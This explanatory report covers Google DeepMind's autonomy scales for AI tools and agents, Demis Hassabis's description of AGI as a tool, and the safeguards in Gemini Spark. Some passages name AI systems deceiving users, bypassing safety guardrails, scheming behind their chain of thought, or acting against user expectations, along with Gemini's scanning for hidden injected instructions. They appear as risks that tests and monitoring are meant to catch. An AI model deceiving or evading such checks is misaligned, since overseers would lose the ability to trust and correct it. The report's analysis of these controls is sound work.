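# Google DeepMind's assistants, agents and world models, and its leaders' description of AGI as a tool

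## What counts as a tool, an assistant, an agent and a world model

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, who ran it until August 2026 and now chairs it, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a tool that serves people. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. The laboratory builds assistants that carry out errands, agents that operate web browsers and play video games, and world models that generate environments where such agents can train. Whether his description fits those systems depends largely on what these terms mean, and the laboratory's researchers have published definitions of most of them.

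### One hotel stay, four systems

Suppose a woman needs a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, at no more than 150 euros a night.

With a search engine, she types a query, opens a few of the links, compares prices and fills in the booking form herself. With a chatbot, she describes the trip and gets back a shortlist with a reason for each hotel, but she still does the booking. An assistant can check her calendar for the dates, search the hotel sites, pick a room and fill in the form, then ask her before paying. An agent that books unattended pays without asking. She told it months ago to find a room whenever a trip appears in her calendar, and she learns about the Lisbon hotel from the receipt.

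The same language model could power the chatbot, the assistant and the agent. They differ in how much of the work the traveler does and when the software needs her input. The word "tool" fits the search engine easily, but it gets harder to apply as the software takes over more of the steps, even though the trip is hers in every case.

Engineers also use "tool" to mean something an agent uses to do its work, such as a browser, calculator or payment service. "Tool use" in technical papers has this narrower meaning, while Hassabis's claim is about the whole system.

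### The autonomy scale

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale for differences of this kind, by analogy with the levels of autonomous driving. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, one of its founders.

Morris and colleagues first grade what a system can do. "Emerging" performance equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" performance beats everyone. A narrow system reaches its grade on a limited set of tasks and a general one on most cognitive tasks. A separate scale for autonomy describes how a person and a system share the work. The last column below gives the capability at which they think each arrangement is likely to succeed.

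| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Typing in a text editor | – |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the whole task and automates routine parts of it | A search engine; a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | A language model that summarises documents | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
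| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess with a chess-playing AI | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI drives; the person guides, gives feedback or does sub-tasks | AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Exceptional AGI; superintelligence |

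Most of the hotel example fits these levels. At level 0, the woman rings hotels from a printed guide. The search engine is at level 1. The chatbot is at level 2, because its shortlist may well decide where she stays but it produces the list only when she asks. At level 3, the system might suggest travelling a day earlier for a cheaper room, she might reply that she has a meeting, and they would settle the plan together. At level 4, the system runs the search and the booking while she corrects it. The agent that books unattended is at level 5.

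The assistant that asks before paying is harder to classify. It drives the interaction and the user gives feedback, which suggests level 4. But Morris and colleagues also expect a level 5 agent to know when to consult a human, so asking before it pays doesn't rule out level 5. The level would depend on whether the user supervises the booking as it runs or only answers one question at the end.

"Tool" and "agent" are four levels apart on the company's own scale. Morris and colleagues list de-skilling and the disruption of established industries as risks at the tool level, and misalignment (a system pursuing something other than what people intended) and concentration of power as risks at the agent level. Their one example of an agent is a personal assistant. They published the scale in a 2024 position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, to give researchers and regulators a common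 vocabulary, not to set company policy.

### Capability and autonomy

The scale allows an AGI to be used as a tool. Morris and colleagues hold that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people use. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner will still need one that she steers herself. Similarly, a developer might build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously, or might give it more freedom in some settings than in others. They also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who observed that high automation can coexist with high human control.

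On this scale, "AGI is a tool" must therefore be a claim about deployment. A system that could run at level 5 is a tool only while someone chooses to run it at level 1.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes the separation further by treating autonomy as a setting that a developer can change while the model, the software it can access and the task stay the same. It defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (*Consultant* here means the person, whereas for Morris and colleagues it means the AI. Readers of *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which sets out both scales, could easily confuse them.) The user of the hotel assistant that stops at the payment page is an approver. An observer can only read activity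 logs and press an emergency off-switch. This level allows less user involvement than Morris and colleagues' top level, where the agent still consults people when it should.

All five of these levels describe agents, even the lowest, where the software works like a copilot and leaves the planning to the user. Feng and colleagues put Operator, a 2025 OpenAI product, at level 2. So you can't tell how much autonomy a product has from the fact that its company calls it an agent.

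Autonomy in this sense is easier to define than to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a task without help, then gradually adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. The least involvement it needs determines its autonomy level. But a more capable system needs less help, so it would score as more autonomous even if its developer had designed it to ask permission before every action. The test would measure how much autonomy a system could handle, which is useful to know, but not how much its designers gave it.

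### An assistant is a kind of agent

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest definition of an assistant from Google DeepMind and its partners. It defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with what the user expects.

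They use "agent" to mean something that can perceive its environment and act on it autonomously in pursuit of goals. In their example, an assistant books a restaurant. It identifies missing information, asks about cuisine, place and time, looks at the user's calendar, searches the web, checks the options with the user, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's form. They also expect assistants to take over booking flights and hotels. They contrast agents with digital tools such as translators, calculators and compilers, which perform a task in a predetermined way. A section headed "From AI Tools to AI Assistants" describes older components, such as the image classifier inside a photo app, as tools that each complete one step of a fixed sequence.

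Two parts of the definition limit how far the assistant may go. The first is "bounded autonomy": the assistant plans and acts within the scope of the user's goals, and should not set and pursue goals of its own. The second is that it must act in line with the user's expectations as well as her instructions. If the Lisbon hotels are full and the assistant finds a bargain forty kilometres away, it should check with her before booking, because she would not have expected that.

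Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function, partly so that an assistant which emails the wrong person still counts as an assistant, one that has malfunctioned. They say they constructed the definition to suit ethical and social analysis and did not derive it from how people use the word. It therefore doesn't prove that everything sold as an "assistant" is an agent, but it does show that the laboratory's own ethicists class products that plan and act as agents. *Beyond Intelligence*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's web page for an event held at Stanford with Google DeepMind, also classifies assistants as a subset of AI agents, more closely tethered to their users.

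### What a world model predicts

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, including how it changes in response to actions. In the usual notation it estimates

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken then, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that the model has learned from data. The expression reads as the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. If the state is a booking page with one room left and the action is a click on "Reserve", a good model might put 90% on a payment page coming next and 10% on a notice that the room has gone. Feeding each prediction back in as the new present state lets the model look several actions ahead.

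The formula does not specify which action to take, so an agent also needs a *policy*, a rule that selects an action for each state. In Dreamer, the system described in *Dream to Control* (2019), a learned transition model predicts the next state from the previous state and action, and a reward model scores the states. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible along imagined sequences. The current use of "world model" goes back to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which drew on Schmidhuber's work since 1990. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside the "dream" that its world model generated, then transferred the policy to the real game.

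A world model can also be used to compare actions, including ones the agent never takes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a method for text-based environments. The model predicts what the agent would observe after each of several candidate actions, and the method estimates the value of each predicted situation. The agent always takes its first candidate action, so the estimates do not affect what it does at that step. For example, if a hotel-booking agent's first candidate were "Reserve", it would click that, and the method would still compare the likely result with that of clicking "See other dates".

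*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers' loose use of "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. For this report, what matters is whether the model accounts for actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes models that only produce plausible video, because predictions that ignore a robot's actions are of little help in choosing them. Google DeepMind also includes actions in its usage. When announcing the company's Genie 3 model, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) described world models as letting agents predict how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it.

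So a world model on its own is not an agent, but a general agent may need a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, with limited shortfall from the best achievable success rate, must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. The bound on the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of goals the agent can handle, roughly the number of steps it has to plan for. The original proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and a hotel website doesn't meet that condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption. Both results concern idealised agents, but they give a reason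 to regard work on world models and work on general agents as parts of one programme, even when a company presents them as separate products.

### Five questions to ask of a system

The labels overlap too much to settle a case by themselves. These questions are more specific:

1. Who sets the goal? In all four hotel systems it is the traveller. With the unattended agent she set it once, in general terms, and the agent works out what it means for each trip.
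2. Who chooses the steps? She does with the search engine, and largely does with the chatbot. The assistant and the agent choose their own. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) separates AI as a tool from AI as an autonomous agent on much the same ground: people give a tool tightly specified instructions, and give an agent mainly high-level goals and constraints.
3. Who starts the system, and who approves what it does? A search engine waits for a query, while a change in her calendar can set off the unattended agent. Approval also comes in degrees. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.
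4. Can people watch the system and stop it? A log that she reads after the payment has gone through is worth less to her than a pause button before it.
5. Do its makers treat it as having ends of its own? This asks about design and description, and needs no theory of machine consciousness. Gabriel and colleagues call assistants agents while making no claim that they have beliefs or desires, and their definition withholds independent goals.

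A system can be outside the user's control on the second question and under it on all the others. A person hired to act for somebody else is in roughly this position. Before online booking, the traveller might have gone to a travel agent, who would have picked the hotel, negotiated the rate and paid with her money without consulting her on each step. He would have been an agent in every sense discussed here, and also her means of getting a room. Software could serve her in the same way. It would then be an agent because of how it works and an instrument because of whose purposes it serves.

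The comparison has a weakness, because the travel agent also had his own interests and could steer her towards the hotel that paid him the highest commission. Gabriel and colleagues raise a related concern about assistants. A notebook can extend its owner's memory but can't act against her expectations, whereas an assistant has enough autonomy to do so. Calling an agent an instrument therefore assumes that it stays within its instructions and that its client can find out when it doesn't. An older theoretical dispute over tools and agents concerns whether that assumption could hold for a system much more capable than its client.

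## What Google DeepMind's leaders say when they call AGI a tool

Hassabis usually makes the tool claim in passing, in interviews, a talk to students and a policy essay, and he doesn't always mean the same thing by it. The word can carry three separate claims:

1. AGI exists to serve science and people. This is a claim about its purpose.
2. People stay in control of it. This is a claim about control.
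3. It is not an entity with a mind, or with a standing that people would have to respect. This is a claim about its status.

Any of these three claims can be true without the others. A guide dog serves its owner and obeys her, but it has a mind. A fire that a farmer lights to clear a field serves his purpose and has no mind, but he may lose control of it. A listener who hears "tool" could easily think Hassabis has made all three claims when he has made only one.

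### From "ultimate tool" to "intelligent tools"

Hassabis explains the phrase "ultimate tool" most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a dialogue with James Manyika in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Manyika, the interviewer, is a colleague of his, a senior vice president at Google and Alphabet. Hassabis uses the phrase to describe AI's purpose, saying he has always seen AI as "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge". He has in mind questions such as what time and gravity are, on which he thinks there has been little progress in fifty years.

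He also says today's techniques suit problems that involve searching an enormous number of combinations, have a clear objective to maximise or minimise, and come with enough data, or a good enough simulator, to learn which combinations are plausible. An average protein, for example, could take roughly $10^{300}$ shapes, and AlphaFold, his usual example of AI in science, learned from about 150,000 known structures to search only a tiny fraction of them. People choose the problem and define a good answer, and the machine does the searching. This lets people direct much of the work, but only if somebody can write the objective down.

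On the laboratory's own autonomy scale, protein folding is the example for level 4, so even AlphaFold does not count as a tool. Hassabis evidently isn't using the scale's terms. He seems to call AlphaFold a tool because of what scientists do with its results, regardless of who or what carries out the steps.

In May 2026, days after Google's I/O developer conference, Hassabis spoke at Stanford with the university's president, Jonathan Levin. McDowell (2026) published the transcript. His remarks were still about what AI is for. Hassabis again described his life's work as an attempt to build "the ultimate tool for science", and he recalled the plan he took to investors in 2010, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He also spoke of tools in the plural, meaning products that anyone can pick up. He said AI was popular with young people in India because it gave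 them "basically the same tools" that they would once have had to go to Silicon Valley for.

When a student asked what he would not want AI to touch, Hassabis recommended "that we build our first systems as tools, intelligent tools", and said this was enough of a challenge "because that's already AGI". Researchers could then use those tools to study neuroscience and philosophy, define consciousness more rigorously and test systems against that definition. Only then might society decide whether to "cross the second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious. To cross the Rubicon is to pass a point of no return, and the first one, by implication, is AGI.

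Here Hassabis is giving advice about status. He thinks that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable", so developers can choose to build one without the other. He feels that current systems aren't conscious, though he acknowledges that others disagree. His advice is weaker than a claim that AGI can't have a mind, but it is more demanding in one respect, because it also covers systems that only seem conscious. A company could go against it just by giving a chatbot a convincing enough personality. He suggested that users can probably already feel differences of opinion on this when they try the leading chatbots.

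In that answer, Hassabis contrasts tools with conscious entities, not with agents. Earlier in the same talk, he explained why he had said at I/O that humanity was standing in "the foothills of the singularity", by which he means the new era that AGI will bring. His first piece of evidence was that agents and their use of software had become genuinely useful in people's work this year. An agent that books hotels but has no inner life would not cross the second Rubicon. So the Stanford recommendation doesn't rule out any of Google's agents, and pointing to one isn't enough to show that Hassabis has contradicted it.

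Hassabis's next statement came in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a policy essay of 14 July 2026 that proposes an American standards body to test the most capable models. Near the end he writes that AGI "has the potential to be the ultimate tool for advancing science and medicine", which he had said of AI in general in Daedalus. He adds that to achieve this, "we need to get the technical foundations right". He is therefore describing a good outcome that people have to work for, rather than claiming that AGI will be a tool whatever anyone does.

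The Wall Street Journal Magazine profiled him in October 2026, and Mint carried the article under the title *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He told the magazine, "You have to have the tool first." He said that building the tool was fascinating, but that what people could do with it was even more fascinating.

He repeats the claim about purpose most often. He does not promise in any of these remarks that people will stay in control of AGI. His comments on timing and safeguards show what he thinks about that.

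### A tool "for the next decade or so"

In Daedalus, Manyika asked whether AI is a tool, a collaborator or something else. Hassabis answered that "for the next decade or so" scientists should think of it as an amazing tool, useful for number crunching, pattern matching and low-level coding or engineering. Human experts would supply the conjectures and hypotheses, and the tools would make them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He said the period after that was hard to predict, "but perhaps these systems will become more like collaborators".

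A collaborator is two levels above a tool on the autonomy scale, so Hassabis tentatively thinks the word "tool" may stop being accurate. Whether he expects that before or after AGI depends on his estimate of when AGI will arrive, which has changed.

The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces them from December 2025. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* compares the Stanford date with the one Hassabis had given in January at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

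| When and where | His estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, to Axios | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026, Stanford | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal Magazine | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

A decade from early 2026 ends around 2036, which was also the far end of his range for AGI in January. So in January, "a tool for the next decade" could have meant, roughly, a tool until AGI arrives. On the October estimate, AGI arrives seven or eight years before the decade ends. Either AGI itself will be a tool for most of that time, or the collaborators will come before the decade ends. His Stanford answer supports the first reading, since he said there that the intelligent tools would already be AGI. He also still spoke in terms of a decade at Stanford, telling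 the students that understanding how the tools work would help them for "the next 10 years at least".

That reading is hard to reconcile with his definition of AGI. In Daedalus he says an AGI must be able to come up with a useful new hypothesis. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would also want to know whether it could invent a game as elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo, the laboratory's Go-playing program, only found new strategies within the game. He calls asking the right question the hardest part of science and says today's systems can't do it.

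But in his account of the tool decade, people come up with the hypotheses. A system that can't form a worthwhile hypothesis fits that account but doesn't meet his definition of AGI. Once a system can, it meets this part of the definition, and scientists have to decide whether to let it form them. The head of a laboratory could require every research question to come from a member of staff, but the laboratory would have to keep to that policy even as the machine's questions became better than the staff's. Nobody needs such a policy yet, because the machines aren't good enough.

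There are reasons to be cautious about the dates. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, shares Hassabis's definition and expects no AGI this decade. The Free Press Journal, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. For instance, the October profile gives his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, but he said five to ten at Davos. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology seriously. If Marcus is right, the tool decade may pass without any AGI. Hassabis's own two statements would still be hard to reconcile, even if neither proved to be an accurate forecast.

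### Keeping control of agents

After I/O in May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that today's agents were essentially a practice run for AGI, in Tom's Guide's paraphrase. Tom's Guide also attributes part of his growing confidence about AGI to companies' progress with autonomous agents.

Much of the research that Hassabis thinks will lead to AGI also makes better agents. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an interview at Davos, he said that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, along the lines of continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material that a model can take into account at once) and better long-term reasoning and planning. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein without remembering the last one, but an assistant that runs someone's errands for months would need nearly everything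 on that list.

At Stanford he said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps one like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime researchers would have taken parts of the work to make specialised systems, "more AlphaFolds", and used them to cure diseases. Instead, chatbots turned general language models into an important commercial technology. The companies are now in what he calls a prisoners' dilemma, in which a developer who takes longer to make something safer loses ground to one who just releases it.

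This frank account is evidence against reading the tool claim as a description of the whole industry's course. The word "tool" best suits specialised scientific systems, because people set the question and the objective in advance. He says competition pulled the laboratories towards general systems sooner than he wanted.

Hassabis makes his clearest statement about control in the July essay, a few paragraphs before he calls AGI the potential ultimate tool. He writes that the world will need "robust safeguards to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". A recursively self-improving system helps to build a more capable version of itself, which then does the same. Hassabis proposes that laboratories share their most capable models with the standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had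 proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States. If the danger were serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Something can be a tool and still need safeguards, as a chainsaw needs a guard. But the tests he proposes for agents would look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. He also wants models to generate text that people can read, so that people can follow the models' reasoning. Unlike a chainsaw's guard, these are precautions against a system that works against the people using it and hides that it is doing so. Gabriel and colleagues raised the same worry about assistants.

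Other researchers at the laboratory also treat control as unfinished. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on AI safety there, have written an essay on reasoning transparency for the DeepMind Institute, a forum that Google set up in September 2026. They describe a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, as a window through which people can watch for scheming, and say that "we must strive to keep that window open".

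So Hassabis is saying that AGI will be a tool, in the sense that people control it, if the safeguards work. Calling it a tool beforehand is no reason to expect the safeguards to work.

### AGI as a society of agents

Manyika, who raised the tool question in Daedalus, has since put his name to a rather different description of AGI. The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September 2026. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and outside. Hassabis, Manyika and Shane Legg wrote its introduction, and the Institute has republished the July essay.

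On 24 September it published *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay by Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026). They suggest that AGI may not be a single general-purpose mind, but may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) had made a similar argument in March, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They wrote that the old vision of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence was almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption. They expect AI to develop more as life did in its major evolutionary transitions, which Bratton and colleagues describe as highly social.

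*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes more of the September argument. An agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" of models, memory stores and software that come together temporarily and regroup as circumstances change. Much of the intelligence lies in the scaffold, the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the parts, and a good scaffold can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Bratton and colleagues add that how well a role is performed doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills it.

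Suppose a chemist wants a new solvent. One agent reads the literature, another proposes molecules, a third rejects the toxic ones, and a scheduling program selects which agent runs next. The chemist set the goal, and the result is for her. If a toxic molecule gets through, though, she may not be able to tell whether the third agent made a mistake or the scheduler never called it. She could switch everything off, but she still wouldn't know which part to fix.

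This picture fits Hassabis's definition of AGI, which concerns what a system can do and leaves open how many parts it has. It also fits the purpose claim, because a society of agents can look for cures as readily as a single model can. But it makes the control claim much harder to state. Bratton and colleagues write that people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" a network of agents and people. People live within institutions, and an institution can serve its members well while being very hard for any one of them to steer. If AGI takes this form, asking who controls it will be more like asking who controls a government or a market than who controls a telescope.

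Neely, who advises companies on AI governance from Sydney, accepts the argument about performance but not its implications for responsibility. He argues that anyone or anything may fill a role, but a named person has to own the system that fills it. He suggests asking companies which executive owns the whole arrangement, and who would find out first if it changed its own configuration overnight. Naming an owner would mean that someone answers for the network's use, as with ordinary tools, though it wouldn't do much to help that person understand what the network was doing.

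An essay by three authors doesn't bind the company, and one of them, Benjamin Bratton, is a visiting researcher. But Manyika is among Google's most senior executives, and within a year he was published as both the interviewer for "the ultimate tool" and a co-author of "societies of agents". Hassabis prefers to describe AGI as a tool, but Google's leadership also describes it in other ways.

### Who speaks for the products

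Until August 2026 Hassabis ran the organisation that built the systems, which gave his remarks particular authority. He signed the July essay as chief executive. Three weeks later, on 5 August, Google published two staff memos under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, one from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and one from Hassabis. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities".

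Koray Kavukcuoglu took those over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team and led work on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Until August he was the laboratory's chief technology officer. He now oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and the developer products. Pichai said more than 950 million people use the app each month.

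The jobs may have changed less than the titles. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", and he still advises them on models and research. But the memos separate two subjects that used to belong to one person. Pichai discusses Hassabis under the heading of AGI and science, and says the new role will let Hassabis put his full attention on shaping the future of AGI. He discusses Kavukcuoglu under a separate heading for models and products, where he emphasizes moving fast.

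As a result, the person who most often calls AGI a tool no longer runs the teams that decide how much a Google assistant may do without asking. His October remarks, made as a chair and adviser, are good evidence of what he hopes AGI will be for, but weaker evidence of how the next version of Gemini Spark, Google's assistant, will handle a payment.

Kavukcuoglu contributed no message to the August announcement, so we can't tell from it whether he shares the tool description. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis used the word "tool" or "agent" in the memos. Pichai wrote of momentum, demand and the frontier, and Hassabis of Gemini "delivering helpful experiences everywhere". That is ordinary language for a staff memo, and it would be wrong to read a change of doctrine into it. But it means that evidence about the products has to come mostly from what they can do, when they prompt for permission, and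 what Google's engineers write about where they are heading.

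## From Project Astra to Gemini Spark: the universal assistant

The Gemini app now includes an agent that can read a person's email, browse websites for her, phone a garage to book a service and, in the United States, pay with her card. Google launched it in May 2026 as Gemini Spark and renamed it Tasks in October, though parts of its help pages still used the old name. Spark is the closest Google has come to what it calls a universal assistant, a single one that draws on its user's context and acts across all her devices. The idea goes back to Project Astra, a research prototype that mostly watched, listened and talked.

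### Project Astra and Gemini Live

Google first showed Astra in May 2024. The user points a phone camera at her surroundings and talks, and Astra answers questions about what it sees and hears. Astra takes in video and sound continuously, rather than one message at a time like a chatbot, so it needs some record of what it has already seen and heard. If she asks where she left her keys, the answer may be in a few frames from when the camera passed over the hall table. Short-term memory keeps that material available during a session, and long-term memory keeps details from earlier conversations. Astra can also call other services to look up information such as a shop's opening hours.

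Continuous input also requires an assistant to make some choices about its user's attention, even if it only talks. A chatbot replies when it gets a message, but a camera feed has no messages in it, so Astra's researchers have had to study when the assistant should speak unprompted. An assistant that is slow to speak may stay silent while a pan burns, but making it quicker to speak also makes it more likely to interrupt phone calls. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, it has to get better at predicting what its user would want to hear.

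Hassabis set out the larger plan in May 2025, in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*. The Gemini app was to become an assistant that does everyday tasks, takes care of "mundane admin" and recommends things its user might enjoy. Astra would contribute video understanding, screen sharing and memory. Project Mariner, a prototype that operates a web browser, would contribute much of the ability to act. Hassabis also wrote that turning Gemini into a world model was a critical step towards the assistant.

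Google has moved Astra's abilities into Gemini Live, the spoken mode of the Gemini app, and Astra now exists mainly as a set of features in Gemini. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* describes how users can search, summarise, archive or delete their email by voice. Live also remembers past conversations and can draw on users' Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google has since built Live into the ordinary chat, so users can switch between talking and typing and show Gemini what they are looking at.

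Smart glasses were still a plan at the start of 2026. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that Google had "a big project on smart glasses" and that the AI was "only just about there" to make them viable. He wanted people to have the same assistant on their computer, browser, phone and glasses, with the option of carrying their context from one to another. When the interviewer mentioned hoping to have a pair by "the holidays next year", Hassabis replied that this was the idea.

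### From Spark to Tasks

Spark can work when nobody is talking to it. Sundar Pichai announced it at Google's I/O conference on 19 May 2026. Gizmodo (2026) reported that it ran on the Gemini 3.5 Flash model and on virtual machines in Google's cloud, so it could keep working after its user closed their laptop. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who demonstrated it, had it draft an email in his own style from his documents, emails and chats. He also had it list who was coming to a block party and what each guest was bringing, and update the list as replies arrived.

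In an interview that week, published as Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026), Hassabis traced Spark back to the laboratory's game-playing programs. "AlphaGo was an agent," he said, and so were the earlier Atari systems. In his voice-over at the start of the same I/O keynote, he had called AI "the ultimate tool" for solving scientific problems. He seems comfortable with both "agent" and "tool". But AlphaGo's mistakes could only lose a game of Go, while Spark's can do more harm because it acts on people's inboxes and bank cards.

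At first Google offered Spark only to trusted testers and to American subscribers on its most expensive plans, from $100 a month. In October Google merged it into the main Gemini chat, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*. Late that month Google still excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. On 17 November Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Spark was free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. It now runs on a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, which relays a report by The Verge.

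The November release also lets the agent phone businesses, make appointments and buy things, and lets people send it jobs by text message or email, reports Steele (2026) in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*. In *Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) explain that Google built a new computing service because existing ones could not run "hundreds of millions of these agents".

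### What the user sets up

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the product's main help page, divides the work into tasks, schedules and skills. A task is a goal, such as planning a business trip to London. A schedule starts work on a task at a set time or when something happens, such as a flight delay. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a kind of job, and Gemini can pick one without being told to. Up to 15 tasks can run at once, and a panel beside each one lists Gemini's finished, current and planned steps.

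The user also controls what Spark can access. Connections to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and more than 50 outside services, including OpenTable and Instacart, are off by default, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* says that on a Mac, Spark can open only the files that the user has given it permission to use. Hassabis emphasised this control in May, saying that users should have "full control over what it has access to". He was comparing Spark with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that he considered too insecure for real work.

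Limiting what an agent can access is useful, but it doesn't control what the agent does with that access. With Gmail and Calendar connected, Spark can reply to emails, forward them, accept invitations and cancel meetings. It can do more in a browser, using either the user's own copy of Chrome, where it can reach every site she is signed in to, or a remote browser on Google's computers, which keeps working after she shuts her laptop and saves her logins. Android Authority points out that Chrome already holds many people's passwords, payment methods and browsing history, so letting Spark use it takes much more trust than asking an AI to summarise an article.

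An American user can also set a spending limit for Gemini's purchases, and Gemini still needs her explicit confirmation before it charges anything, according to GSMinfo's *Google зробила свого ШІ-агента Gemini Tasks безкоштовним*, a Ukrainian report on the November release. The payment system sends the shop a token instead of the real card number. The confirmation lets her notice if Gemini has picked the wrong phone charger, and the limit caps the loss if she taps "yes" without reading. Gemini can also read a linked bank account, but Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) reports that it cannot move money there.

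### An electricity bill, step by step

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* follows one job through the company's safeguards. A customer gets an electricity bill for $389 and asks Gemini to find out why. In the table, she might then have Gemini move her to a cheaper tariff.

| Stage | What the software does | What the customer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing yet | She asks what happened, and tells Gemini to look at the utility's website and her old statements |
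| Start | Opens an isolated virtual machine to work in | Whether Gemini may browse, if it is going to use her own Chrome |
| Sign-in | Stops at the utility's login page and hands her the browser | Whether to sign in, which she does herself or through a saved login that she has approved |
| Reading | Goes through emails, PDF statements and pages about rates, and scans them for hidden instructions | Nothing |
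| Analysis | Writes and runs scripts that compare her hourly usage with peak prices | Usually nothing; Gemini may ask her to confirm a risky command |
| Answer | Reports that her heat pump has been switching on at about 4 p.m., when rates are highest, and compares other tariffs | Whether to do anything about it |
| New tariff | Returns to the website, hands over the login again, prepares the change and pauses | Whether to go ahead |

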